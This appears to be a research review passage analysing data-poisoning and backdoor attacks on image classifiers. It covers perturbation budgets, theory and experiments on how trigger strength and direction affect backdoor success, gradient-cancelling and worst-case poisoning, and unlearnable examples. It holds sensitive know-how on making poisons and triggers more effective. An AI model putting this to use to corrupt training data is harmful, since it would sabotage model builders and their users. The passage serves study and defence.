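Researchers limit ε mainly so that poisoned images look normal and correctly labelled. The usual values come more from convention than from measurement. Schwarzschild and colleagues took 8/255 from research on evasion attacks. They also showed that, under looser limits, Convex Polytope at 25.5/255 made an image of an aeroplane very noisy, and feature collision, which penalises large changes but does not cap them, made a cat unrecognisable. The last three rows of the Bullseye table therefore use perturbations that a person might well notice.

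Visibility also depends on the image. *Witches' Brew* uses 16/255 on ImageNet photographs, which are much larger than CIFAR-10 images, and describes the poisons as "only barely distinguishable" from the originals even side by side. Yet a survey on spotting altered bird photographs in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used ε = 8/255 for its example of a "highly perturbed image" and ε = 1/255 for its example of a change that is difficult to see.

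Tests suggest that human inspection is a weak safeguard. In *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which concerns image generators, three annotators checked each of 120 pairs containing poisons at 8/255, and the study counted only one pair (0.83%) as suspicious. The paper calls this evidence limited. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) tested a backdoor attack instead. Twenty participants, briefed on what triggers look like, tried to pick the one poisoned image out of five and did no better than chance.

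The broadest test, part of the work on Meta-Sift, covered 16 attacks and 48 professional annotators. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) introduced Meta-Sift, a method for finding clean training data. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) report in *SAGE* that the annotators missed over 86% of the poisons with altered features and correct labels, which is close to chance. The figure pools different attacks, so it doesn't show at what ε people start to notice, but it suggests that a limit chosen to get past human inspectors may be stricter than necessary.

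Software can defeat changes that people can't see. When Chen and colleagues compressed all the training images as JPEG files, their attack's success dropped from 90.13% to 0.07%. Clean accuracy also dropped, from 91.99% to 83.60%, a much larger loss than the 0.16 points caused by the attack.

### Comparing budgets across papers

Schwarzschild and colleagues reran four attacks, with 100 trials each, under conditions close to those in the original papers, then reduced the perturbation limit to 8/255. Two of the attacks are backdoors, and the reduced limit applies to their poisoned training images.

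| Attack | Limit in the original setting | Success there | Success at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Penalty only | 92% | 7% |
| Convex Polytope | 25.5/255 | 88% | 80% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 16/255 | 86% | 10% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 16/255 | 69% | 59% |

Feature collision goes from first place to last. Convex Polytope loses only 8 points when its limit shrinks by more than two thirds, roughly as expected from the Bullseye plateau. A ranking based on the original papers would mostly have reflected how large a perturbation each attack was allowed.

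Stating the poisoning fraction η alongside ε doesn't solve the problem, because an attack's success can also depend on the size of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues held η at 1% and increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000, which raised the number of poisons from five to 500. Convex Polytope's success fell from 100% to 26%, while feature collision's rose from 46% to 78%.

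Some attacks also change images in ways that ε doesn't measure. MetaPoison can shift an image's colours before it adds a perturbation of up to 8/255. The original feature collision attack blends a faint copy of the target into each base image. Notation varies between papers too. An ε of 0.1 in the Bullseye paper is the same as 25.5 in a paper that counts brightness steps, and Xu and colleagues use ε for the poisoning fraction.

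The victim's training routine can matter as much as the budget. When Schwarzschild and colleagues used the standard steps of normalising images and adding random crops and flips, feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 42% and Convex Polytope's from 88% to 37%. Their benchmark therefore fixes the training routine, the perturbation limit, the number of poisons and the random choice of targets. Even then, no attack did best in every setting. The Bullseye attack led by a wide margin when the attacker had the victim's frozen network, but it succeeded 2.3% of the time when the victim trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, compared with 26% for *Witches' Brew*.

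The number of poisons in these experiments may also be unrealistically high. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and found that the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. In a dataset with 1,000 equal classes, an attacker who controlled 10% of one class could reach only η = 0.01%, a hundredth of the fraction in most of these tests.

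## Backdoor attacks: a stronger training trigger can weaken the attack

A backdoor attack has two trigger strengths. The training strength, α, is how far the trigger moves the poisoned training examples, and it is the attack's perturbation size. The test strength is how far the trigger moves the inputs that the attacker later gives to the trained model. The attacker can choose the training strength freely, but circumstances often limit the test strength, since a sticker on a stop sign can only be so large. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* analyses what happens when α grows and the test strength stays fixed. In its model, attack success rises to a peak and then falls, while clean accuracy keeps rising, so both premises of the trade-off claim are false past the peak.

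### The model

The data have two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each example x has p features, normally distributed around μ in the positive class and around −μ in the negative class. Both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The attacker takes a fraction η of the training set, all from the negative class, adds αv to each of these examples and relabels them +1. The unit vector v gives the trigger's direction. At test time, the attacker adds α_test·v to negative inputs to try to make the model classify them as positive.

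The learner computes a score θ·x for each input x, where θ is a list of weights, and predicts the positive class if the score is above zero. Training minimises the average loss over n examples plus a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², which keeps the weights small. With the squared loss, training pushes the score towards +1 for examples labelled positive and towards −1 for those labelled negative.

Here the number of features p is comparable to the number of examples n, and the ratio p/n approaches a fixed number κ as both grow. Classical statistics usually assumes far more examples than features. The setting here is closer to image data, where a few thousand examples may have a few thousand pixel values each.

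Two quantities determine how the trained model behaves. The trigger alignment h_v is the average value of v·θ, which is how much the score rises per unit of trigger. The benign alignment h_μ is the average value of μ·θ, which is also the average score of a clean positive example.

### Why trigger alignment peaks

For the squared loss, and a trigger direction nearly unrelated to the class means, the trigger alignment is approximately

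h_v(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²)

with

A = η · τg_vv · (1 + 2(1 − η)τg_μμ)

B = 1 + τg_μμ

C = η · τg_vv · (1 + (1 − η)τg_μμ)

Here g_vv = v·Rv and g_μμ = μ·Rμ, where R = (λI + τΣ)⁻¹ and I is the identity matrix. τ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on Σ, λ and κ, but not on α. With little regularisation (a small λ), τg_vv is roughly 1 divided by the variance of the data along the trigger, and τg_μμ measures how far apart the classes are relative to their spread.

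When α is small, the Cα² term has little effect and the alignment grows in proportion to α. Training has to give the relabelled examples a positive score, and a weight along v does this more effectively the further they are shifted in that direction. When α is large, a small weight is enough. If every poisoned example has moved by 100 units, a weight of about 1/100 along v adds 1 to its score, and under the squared loss a larger weight would overshoot. The alignment then falls roughly as 1/α. It peaks at α² = B/C.

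Losses that never penalise overshooting also produce a peak. Logistic regression's loss is one of these, and it is almost flat for an example that the model already classifies with confidence. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that they barely affect training. The paper proves that for this loss the trigger alignment reaches its maximum at some finite α and then falls to zero at least as fast as (log α)/α. With plenty of data, the model approaches the one that training without the poisoned examples would produce.

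### A worked example

Suppose the features have standard deviation 1 in every direction, μ has length 1 and λ is close to zero, so that τg_μμ = τg_vv = 1. At η = 0.05, the constants are A = 0.145, B = 2 and C = 0.0975, and alignment peaks at α = √(2/0.0975), or about 4.5. At η = 0.01, it peaks at an α of about 10. An attacker with fewer poisoned examples therefore does best with a stronger training trigger, but the highest alignment they can reach falls from 0.164 to 0.075.

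The benign alignment has a similar formula:

h_μ(α) = (A₀ + A₂α²) / (B + Cα²)

where A₀ = (1 − 2η)τg_μμ and A₂ = η(1 − η) · τg_μμ · τg_vv. At η = 0.05 it starts at 0.45 and rises towards 0.487 as α grows. Without any poisoning it would be 0.5. Poisoning therefore lowers the benign alignment, but making the trigger stronger gives part of the loss back.

To turn alignments into error rates, let σ be the standard deviation of the scores within a class. Clean accuracy is Φ(h_μ/σ) and attack success is Φ((α_test·h_v − h_μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In this example, σ² is h_μ² + h_v² + ζ. The noise floor ζ comes from random errors in weights learned from a limited sample. The table assumes 0.32 features per training example and η = 0.05.

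| Training strength α | Trigger alignment | Benign alignment | Clean accuracy | Success with test strength 4 | Success with test strength α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.450 | 74.1% | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.452 | 74.1% | 40.1% | 29.2% |
| 2 | 0.121 | 0.456 | 74.2% | 51.7% | 38.1% |
| 4.5 | 0.164 | 0.468 | 74.6% | 60.5% | 64.9% |
| 10 | 0.123 | 0.481 | 75.5% | 50.7% | 86.0% |
| 20 | 0.071 | 0.485 | 76.0% | 38.4% | 91.2% |

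A model trained on clean data would classify 76.4% of clean inputs correctly and misclassify 23.6% of triggered ones by ordinary error. An attacker who tests with a trigger of 4 has much less success after training with α = 20 than after training with α = 4.5. As in the threshold example, being allowed a larger strength hurts the attacker only if they use it.

### Why clean accuracy rises

At α = 0, the attack consists only of wrong labels. Some ordinary negatives are labeled positive, and because nothing distinguishes them from the other negatives, the model learns to give smaller scores to all examples. A trigger distinguishes the mislabeled examples, and the stronger it is, the less the wrong labels disturb what the model learns about the real difference between the classes.

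Larger scores improve accuracy only because of the noise floor: the weights have random errors of a certain size, which matter more when the useful part of the weights shrinks. With unlimited data there would be no such errors, and multiplying all the weights by the same number would not change any prediction.

With ζ = 0, the same formulas give a dip in clean accuracy instead of a steady rise. In the example, clean accuracy falls from 84.1% at α = 0 to 82.7% at about α = 4.4, the same point at which the attack is strongest, then climbs back towards 84.1% as α grows further. Up to that point, a stronger trigger helps the attacker and lowers clean accuracy, consistent with the trade-off claim. The steady rise in clean accuracy is therefore a result about models with limited data, whereas attack success peaks with or without the noise floor.

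At a fixed α, adding poisoned examples (raising η) always lowers the benign alignment. It strengthens the trigger alignment when the trigger is weak and weakens it when the trigger is very strong, though in the example with η = 0.05 this reversal occurs only at about α = 47.

### Experiments on images

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* tests the theory on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and automobiles, with about 9,600 for training and 2,400 for testing. Each image has 3,072 values, so κ is about 0.32, as in the table above. The trigger brightens a 2 × 2 patch in one corner across all three colours, and the attack relabels the poisoned aeroplanes as automobiles, with η = 0.05. The experiments used 20 training strengths between 0 and 1.5 and a test strength of 0.5. Because the change is spread over 12 values, a strength of 0.5 raises each by about 37 on a scale of 0 to 255, and a strength of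 1.5 raises each by about 110.

The first model was logistic regression on the raw pixels. Averaged over 25 runs, its clean accuracy rose steadily with α, while its attack success peaked and then declined. The same happened with artificial data drawn from normal distributions with the images' means and covariance. Both sets of curves stayed close to the theoretical prediction. According to the theory, the noise floor accounts for about 20% of the variance of the scores on this data, and the trigger accounts for less than 0.5%.

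The second model was ResNet-18, a standard multi-layer image network that the theory doesn't cover. The researchers trained it for 50 passes through the data on each of 25 random splits into training and test images. Clean accuracy again rose with α, and attack success again peaked. This is good evidence that the effect extends beyond linear models, although it comes from one network, two classes and one kind of patch. The researchers also repeated both experiments with other fixed test strengths to check whether the shape of the success curve was specific to a test strength of 0.5.

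### Directions in which the data vary little

A trigger's direction matters as well as its strength. The direction affects h_v only through g_vv, and a larger g_vv gives a higher alignment at every α. The best direction is therefore the one along which clean data vary least. If the standard deviation along the trigger in the worked example were 0.5 instead of 1, the alignment would peak at an α of about 2.3 instead of 4.5, and the peak would double from 0.164 to 0.328. A test trigger of the same size would then raise the score by twice as much.

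The ResNet-18 experiments support this. The researchers set both training and test strength to 0.5 and replaced the corner patch with 20 patterns. Each pattern was a direction in which the images vary independently of the others, and the 20 covered the full range from high to low variance. The attack worked best with the low-variance patterns.

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) had reached the same conclusion about direction with a different analysis in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*. Their attacker picks training examples at random from both classes, shifts them all by the same trigger and gives them all the same label. The trigger is equally strong in training and at test time, and the learner can be flexible enough to fit clean and triggered data separately. Overlap between the clean and triggered data limits such a learner. The bounds on its errors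 include the probability that a clean example lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class mean, measured along the trigger's direction. This probability is smaller when the trigger is longer and when the data vary less in that direction.

Wang and colleagues also worked out how strong a trigger has to be for an attack to succeed, meaning that the poisoned model's errors on clean and triggered inputs shrink with more data as fast as a clean model's errors do. For normally distributed data and the best trigger direction, they proved that the smallest successful trigger grows as √(ln n), where n is the number of training examples. The minimum rises because the clean model improves with more data, but going from a thousand examples to a million raises it by a factor of only about 1.4. If the data don't vary at all in some direction, any trigger in that direction succeeds,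 however small. Pixel data often come close to this, which may explain why triggers that people can't see can work so well.

The results of a small simulation matched the theory. It used 100 two-feature training examples, 20% of them poisoned, and triggers of length 1, 3 and 5 at five different angles. Longer triggers lowered the error on both clean and triggered inputs, and the attack worked best when the trigger was at right angles to the line between the class means. That was also the direction of least variance, so the simulation can't show which of the two properties mattered.

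### When the test trigger grows too

The two analyses use different test triggers, which is why success falls beyond a certain strength in one and rises throughout in the other. In the last column of the table above, where test strength equals training strength, success rises from 25.9% to 91.2% without falling. The weight along v still shrinks roughly as 1/α, but the trigger it multiplies grows as α, so their product levels off instead of falling.

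Granziol and Flynn found the same levelling-off in an earlier model with matched triggers, where the two classes differ only in the poison. With almost no regularisation, the average score of a triggered input is 2α²η/(1 + α²η). At η = 0.01, this is 1.0 for α = 10 and 1.6 for α = 20, and it never exceeds 2. The weight on the trigger peaks at α = 1/√η, which is also 10 at this η.

Most experiments use matched triggers, and they generally show success rising with trigger strength. When Wang and colleagues raised the pixel value of a square patch on CIFAR-10 images from 15 to 30, success rose from 87% to 99% and clean accuracy from 90% to 93%. *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of triggers, found that patch size affected success more than the poisoning fraction did, and that the fraction was nearly irrelevant with a large patch, although a higher fraction lowered clean accuracy more. The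 linear formulas also predict that the fraction has little effect on success when a matched trigger is very strong. In the worked example, such a trigger adds 1.487 to the score at η = 0.05 and 1.497 at η = 0.01.

Other experiments keep the training strength fixed and change the test strength. In the linear model, the trained weights then stay the same, so success rises with α_test as long as the trigger alignment is positive. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, tested this on handwritten digits. Their trigger was a faint ramp in brightness across the image, with a strength of 30 in training. With the digit 7 as the target class and the ramp on 30% of the training 7s, the attack succeeded 49% of the time at a test strength of 30, 61% at 40, 77% at 60 and 87% at 80. Clean accuracy stayed above 97%, and the training images were no more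 conspicuous because only the test trigger was strengthened.

In *A4O*, Vu, Tran and colleagues (2025) weakened three kinds of trigger, which warp, blend or filter the image, until the attack's success rate fell below 90%. The success rate declined as the triggers weakened, and dropped sharply once they were very weak. The paper's text describes weakening the trigger on test images for an already trained model, but its formula pairs each weaker trigger with a model trained on it. The linear model predicts a decline in the first case, and also in the second if the training and test triggers weaken together. Neither version tests whether a stronger training trigger can weaken the attack, because that requires varying the training trigger while keeping the test trigger fixed.

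A mismatch between the trigger's strength in training and at test time can matter a great deal in deep networks. *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* varies the trigger's opacity on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and records, for each training opacity, the lowest success rate over a range of test opacities. The best single training opacity scored 10.61% by this measure, while training on a mixture of strong and faint triggers reached 92.77%. The theory covers only a single α, so its peak is the best result for an attacker who uses one strength, and a varied attack may do better.

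*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) reports that an attack's success is also sensitive to changes in the trigger's location and appearance between training and test. In a linear model, a patch moved to other pixels is orthogonal to v, so the weight the model learned along v doesn't contribute to the attack.

### Attacks that leave labels unchanged

So far most of the poisoned examples have had false labels. To see how much depends on this, suppose the attacker instead adds αv to a fraction η of the training set taken from the positive class and leaves the labels alone. Solving the same squared-loss equations for the worked example gives

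h_v(α) = ηα / (2 + η(2 − η)α²)

The denominator is the same as before, so the peak is still at about 4.5 when η = 0.05, but its height is lower by a factor of 2.9, at 0.057. With correct labels, the model can already classify most poisoned examples from their ordinary features, so it relies less on the trigger. At the peak, a test trigger of strength 4 succeeds 35% of the time, compared with 60.5% when the labels are false. The test trigger needs a strength of 8.7 instead of 2.9 to cause half of the triggered inputs to be misclassified.

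This fits what researchers have found with clean-label backdoors, which keep the labels correct. Barni and colleagues' attack weakened rapidly when they altered less than 20% of the target digit's images. Attacks with false labels need a much smaller share. *Hide in Plain Sight* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a backdoor to detect whether a company has trained on someone's data without permission. It reports that simply adding a trigger without changing labels often gives a very low success rate, and it improves on this partly by amplifying the trigger at test time, for example threefold.

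With correct labels, however, clean accuracy falls slightly as the trigger gets stronger. As α grows, the benign alignment falls from its unpoisoned value of 0.5 to 0.487, and clean accuracy in the example falls from 76.4% to 76.2%. At α = 0 the attack has changed nothing, so a stronger trigger has no damage to undo. The rise in clean accuracy therefore depends on false labels, although trigger alignment peaks with correct labels too. The loss of accuracy is tiny, but its direction is consistent with the trade-off claim.

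### Triggers that resemble a class

The remaining assumption is that the trigger is nearly perpendicular to the difference between the classes. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* argues that this is reasonable because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and because designers of patches don't usually try to imitate a class. However, the triggers in *Hide in Plain Sight* are optimised to take on features of the target class.

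An appendix to *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* gives exact squared-loss formulas for a trigger in any direction. If the trigger in the worked example with false labels and η = 0.05 is instead at 60° to μ, it points partly towards the positive class. The trigger alignment is then already 0.225 at α = 0, because anything that looks a little like a positive raises the score even in an unpoisoned model. The alignment peaks at about α = 2.6 and then falls towards zero. The proof that there is exactly one peak works for any angle unless the trigger and μ are parallel.

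Clean accuracy now rises from 74.1% at α = 0 to about 76.3% near α = 5, then falls towards 72.3%, below its starting value. It falls because a very strong trigger forces the model to put almost no weight along v, which here contains part of the evidence that separates the classes. If v were unrelated to the classes, losing that weight would not reduce accuracy.

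## Indiscriminate attacks: when lower accuracy is the aim

The strength of an indiscriminate attack is the accuracy the model loses, so the attacker doesn't have to balance one against the other. The attacker is limited because the most damaging training examples usually look nothing like real ones, and a victim who notices them can delete them.

### Gradient cancelling

Gradient cancelling is one of the most effective indiscriminate attacks. The attacker first picks a bad model and then looks for poisons that would make training produce it. Training lowers the loss step by step and stops where the gradient, which gives the direction and rate of the loss's steepest rise, is zero. At a bad model θ̂, the clean examples have a gradient well away from zero, so training on them alone would move the parameters somewhere better. The attacker needs poisons with an equal and opposite gradient, and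 therefore minimises

½‖∇L(clean data; θ̂) + ∇L(poisons; θ̂)‖²

If this reaches zero, θ̂ is a stationary point of the training loss on the mixed data. Training a deep network might end at a different point. But if the victim freezes the network and trains only a final linear layer with the usual loss, every stationary point is a minimum, so training ends at a model as bad as the attacker intended.

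The gradient also explains why the size of the poisons matters. In a linear final layer, an example with representation z contributes (p − y)zᵀ to the gradient, where p is the list of the model's class probabilities and y has a one for the labelled class and zeros elsewhere. The length of p − y can't exceed √2, so beyond a certain point a poison can contribute more only if z is longer. With k poisons, each has to cancel on average 1/k of the clean gradient, so the poisons have to be larger when there are fewer of them. The threshold example had a similar trade-off between size and number. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in their unlimited images, where pixel values fell from about 100 times the normal size at 3% poison to about 5 times when there were as many poisons as clean images.

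### The cost of looking real

Lu and colleagues attacked frozen networks in two settings. In what they call fine-tuning, the network had learned its representations from unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, and the victim trained the final layer on the same images with labels. In transfer learning, the network had learned from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and the victim trained the final layer on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 89.71% for fine-tuning and 93.03% for transfer learning. The attacker knew the training data, the network and the training procedure. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the victim lost when the poisons equalled 3% of the clean data (η = 2.9%) and 100% of it (η = 50%).

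| Poisons | Fine-tuning, 3% | Fine-tuning, 100% | Transfer, 3% | Transfer, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, no limit | 29.54 | 36.56 | 39.35 | 43.55 |
| Images close to real ones | 2.50 | 14.38 | 4.40 | 16.98 |
| Representations | 36.61 | 37.56 | 43.02 | 43.02 |
| Representations turned into images by a decoder | 4.22 | 17.46 | 5.11 | 18.97 |
| Images matched to the representations (β = 0.25) | 6.30 | 20.54 | 21.53 | 42.34 |

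The unlimited attacks level off near 37 and 44 points because of the bad models the researchers chose as targets. They made each target by moving the clean final layer's weights a limited distance in a direction that raises the loss. The plateau is therefore weak evidence of how much damage a different target model would allow.

For the second row, the attack penalised each poison for differing from the real image it started from, and kept pixel values within the normal range. These limits removed most of the damage. Even when half the training set was poison, realistic images did less than half the damage that unlimited ones did at 3%. The 4.40 points lost in transfer learning meet Suya and colleagues' standard for an effective attack, but the 2.50 points lost in fine-tuning do not.

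Realistic images did similar damage in transfer learning with other frozen networks, lowering accuracy by 4.28 points for a vision transformer and 4.39 for an image network trained on captions. The drop was 11.03 points when the task was to detect cancer in slides of lymph node tissue. Lu and colleagues suggest that tasks very different from the network's original training data may be more vulnerable. But this task also had two classes instead of ten and only 5,000 training images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

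Requiring realism seems to weaken the attack more when the network is frozen. In earlier work by members of the same group, where the victim trained every layer, similar restrictions reduced the attack's effect by about 10 points at 3%. In fine-tuning with a frozen network, the restrictions reduced it by 27 points.

### From representations back to images

When the attacker can poison representations directly, 3% poison is enough to produce almost exactly the bad model the attacker chose. The last two rows of the table show how much of the accuracy loss remains when the attacker has to turn those representations into images.

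The decoder is a second network that reconstructs images from representations. Lu and colleagues got good reconstructions only when they also gave it the frozen network's intermediate outputs for a real image. Those intermediate outputs then largely determined the decoder's output, so the poisoned images looked normal but had representations far from the intended ones.

The other method searches for each image directly. If ζ is the poisoned representation and x₀ a real image, it minimises

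‖z(x) − ζ‖² + β‖x − x₀‖²

This is the feature collision objective with ζ in place of the target's representation, and a smaller β again allows less realistic images. In fine-tuning at 3%, β = 0.25 kept pixel values within the normal range and lowered the victim's accuracy by 6.30 points. At β = 0.1, accuracy fell by 12.44 points, but pixel values reached three times the normal range. At β = 0.05, it fell by 14.37 points and pixel values reached 5.5 times the range. People could easily pick out the images made with the two smaller values, so those attacks were not stealthy.

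In transfer learning, a minority of conspicuous images caused most of the loss of accuracy. With β = 0.25, 181 of the 1,500 poisoned images had abnormally large values, and removing them cut the loss from 21.53 points to 7.21. With β = 0.1, removing 274 images cut it from 33.45 points to 6.65. The attack with β = 0.1, which was less realistic, was therefore much stronger than the other before these images were removed, but slightly weaker afterwards.

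Lu and colleagues find it surprising that such small changes to representations are so hard to reproduce with images, because research on evasion has shown that tiny changes to an image can move its representation a long way. But moving a representation a long way is easier than moving it to a particular point. In feature collision, the attacker aims for the representation of a real image, so at least one image is known to have it. In gradient cancelling, the attacker can aim for any list of 512 numbers, which may not be the representation of any image, let alone a normal-looking one. This probably accounts for part of the gap, though the researchers leave the question open.

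### Searching for the worst attack on logistic regression

Gradient cancelling fixes the bad model in advance, and a different choice might do more harm. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) choose the model and the poisons together for logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability. Their attacker adds points with fixed labels, split evenly between two classes, and may give each feature any value between its minimum and maximum in the clean training data. The attacker maximises the loss on the clean data, subject to the gradient on the combined clean and poisoned data being zero. Because the learner also penalises large weights, exactly one model meets that condition for any set of poisons, so the condition can replace the training step.

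The gradient condition is hard to handle because it contains a curved function, the sigmoid, of every example's score. Let u be an example's score, with the sign chosen so that a positive u means a wrong answer. The example's loss is ℓ(u) = log(1 + eᵘ). Let ℓ*(a) = a log a + (1 − a) log(1 − a). Then for any a between 0 and 1,

ℓ(u) + ℓ*(a) − au ≥ 0

and the two sides are equal only when a is the sigmoid of u, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The new formulation treats each a as a free variable and requires the left-hand sides, added over all examples, to total no more than zero. Since none of them can be negative, each must be zero, and every a has to equal its sigmoid. The gradient condition turns this requirement into a convex constraint, a kind that solvers handle well. A further substitution makes the gradient condition itself linear, which leaves products of two variables as the only difficult part.

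This approach gives an upper limit on the clean loss that any attack within the budget can cause, whereas running attacks only shows what those attacks can do. In runs of up to an hour, the new formulation gave much tighter limits than the direct one, but proving that an attack was the best possible remained difficult.

To measure accuracy, Moreira Costa and colleagues used a faster search that may miss the best attack. They averaged the results over five random splits of each dataset. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points when the poisons equalled 5% and 20% of the clean training data (η = 4.8% and 16.7%).

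| Dataset | Task | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | Detect forged banknotes | 13.2 | 28.7 |
| Spambase | Detect spam | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| College | Classify universities | 14.4 | 18.5 |
| fgl | Identify window glass | 1.5 | 17.1 |
| Biopsy | Diagnose breast cancer | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| Ionosphere | Classify radar returns | 2.7 | 9.9 |
| OJ | Predict choice of juice brand | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Smarket | Predict stock market direction | 1.2 | 0.3 |

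With 5% poison added, accuracy fell by more than the share of poison on the Banknote, Spambase and College datasets. With 20% added, it did so only on Banknote and Spambase.

On Smarket, the clean model was right only 51.2% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Reversing every answer would lower its accuracy by just 2.4 points, to 48.8%, so this result is not a sign of robustness.

On Spambase, nearly all the drop in accuracy came with the first 5% of poison. The loss on the clean training data, which the attack maximises, kept rising, from about 908 at 5% poison to 998 at 20%. This loss also grows when the model becomes more confident in answers that are already wrong. From 10% poison onwards, the correlation between the model's predictions and the true classes was close to zero, so accuracy could not fall much further unless the attacker could reverse the predictions.

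### Why some datasets lose more

A bound proved by Suya and colleagues helps to explain these differences for linear classifiers. Suppose an attacker adds poisons equal to a share q of the clean data. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the mixed data, so that total can't be higher than the clean model's total on the same data. With the hinge loss, every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so the error rate is never higher than the average loss. Together these give

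error after poisoning ≤ clean model's average loss + q × largest loss a permitted poison can have

For example, if the clean model's average loss is 0.05 and no permitted poison can have a loss above 5, then 3% of poison can't raise the error rate above 0.05 + 0.03 × 5, or 20%. The first term is small when the classes are tight and far apart, and the second when the permitted region doesn't extend far in the direction that the classifier uses to separate the classes.

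Suya and colleagues compared real datasets using two ratios: the distance between the class averages in that direction divided by the spread within the classes, and the same distance divided by the width of the permitted region. Data with higher ratios should be more robust. For handwritten 1s and 7s, the ratios were 6.25 and 0.23, and the best of several attacks raised the error of a support vector machine by 2.4 percentage points at 3% poison. For photographs of dogs and fish, the ratios were 5.14 and 0.05, and the error rose by 7.9 points. For Enron, a collection of spam and legitimate emails, the ratios were 1.18 and 0.01, and the error rose by 31.9 points.

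The clean error rate was a poor guide to how much damage an attack would do. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, clean error was 21.5%, but the attack added only 3.2 points. When the researchers removed the 3% of Enron emails closest to the boundary, clean error dropped to 0.2%, yet the attack still added 33.1 points. On data like Adult, where the clean model already misclassifies many examples, the two ratios track the rise in error only if they are calculated from the examples that model gets right.

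Both studies found spam data highly vulnerable. The size of the permitted region may be one reason, since a poisoned email could contain every listed word at its maximum frequency, which no real email does. Moreira Costa and colleagues suggested such unseen feature combinations as a possible explanation but did not test it. In the Enron experiment, filtering out extreme points shrank the permitted region and reduced the rise in error from 31.9 to 25.6 percentage points.

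Better representations can also protect a linear classifier. Suya and colleagues trained linear models to separate trucks from ships using representations from a series of networks. The better the network, the further apart the classes were and the less damage the attacks did. The correlation between each ratio and the rise in error was −0.98, which they do not present as proof of cause. Clean accuracy may be a poor way to judge a network's representations, however. In the transfer learning experiments of Lu and colleagues, the ImageNet network gave the more accurate model but also the more vulnerable one. The two networks differed in design, training method and training data, so any of these could be responsible.

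### Unlearnable examples

In all the attacks so far in this section, the attacker adds poisons to clean data. Unlearnable examples involve changing every image, and only the limit on ε keeps the attack hidden. The attacker is often the owner of the images, who wants to publish them without letting anyone train a useful model on them.

An indiscriminate attack can choose perturbations that minimise the training loss. The perturbations then become faint patterns that indicate the label. A model can fit the data using these patterns while learning little about the rest of the image, so it fails on clean images, which lack them. An attack can instead maximise the error of a reference model, for instance by adding faint features of one class to images of another. A model trained on these images associates those features with the wrong label.

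Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, tested three versions on CIFAR-10. A model trained on clean images reached 95.5% accuracy. The table gives the accuracy after each attack.

| ε | η | Minimise error | Features of a chosen wrong class | Features of any wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 100% | 34.5% | 50.7% | 75.6% |
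| 4/255 | 100% | 28.5% | 19.7% | 58.5% |
| 6/255 | 100% | 26.8% | 12.3% | 44.2% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 18.9% | 9.2% | 29.7% |
| 8/255 | 95% | 75.6% | 82.1% | 84.2% |
| 8/255 | 80% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 91.2% |

Larger perturbations consistently lowered accuracy, as commonly claimed, but the poisoning fraction mattered more. In all three attacks, leaving 5% of the images clean restored more accuracy than reducing ε from 8/255 to 2/255. This is probably because the clean images have no code, so the model has to learn something about real pictures to fit them. An owner who has already published some unaltered photographs may therefore get little protection from altering the rest.

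The way the victim trains can also weaken the attack. Lu and colleagues used the original error-minimising method from 2021, which cut accuracy from 94.77% to 19.93% when the network was trained from scratch. When training started from a network that had already learned good representations, accuracy fell from 95.22% to 68.79%. When that network was frozen, accuracy fell from 89.71% to 82.16%, about the same drop as a small number of well-chosen poisons caused in the same setting.

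A data collector without a clean network could instead learn representations from the altered images by contrastive learning, which ignores the labels and trains a network to give different views of the same image similar representations. The 2021 method barely reduces the accuracy of this approach, which Wang and colleagues measured at 89.0%, compared with 91.3% on clean data. Their own attacks lowered it to between 32% and 52% by applying the strong cropping and colour changes of contrastive learning while optimising the perturbations. JPEG compression still restored the accuracy of ordinary supervised training to about 84% for all three attacks. Adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately perturbed inputs, restored it to about 80% or slightly more, though other researchers have designed unlearnable examples to withstand that defence.

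### Normal accuracy, fragile model

Clean accuracy measures a model's usefulness only if the inputs it will receive resemble clean test data. In *Deferred Poisoning*, He, Tian and colleagues exploit this with an attack meant to leave the model accurate on clean images but prone to misclassifying slightly noisy ones.

Near an image x, a small change h alters the loss by roughly g·h + ½hᵀHh, where g is the gradient with respect to the pixel values and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. If H is large, the loss can be low at x and still rise steeply nearby. The attack repeatedly trains a model on clean and altered images together, then adjusts the perturbations to keep the loss low while increasing the sum of the squared entries of H. A victim who trains on the altered images gets a model with high curvature around its inputs.

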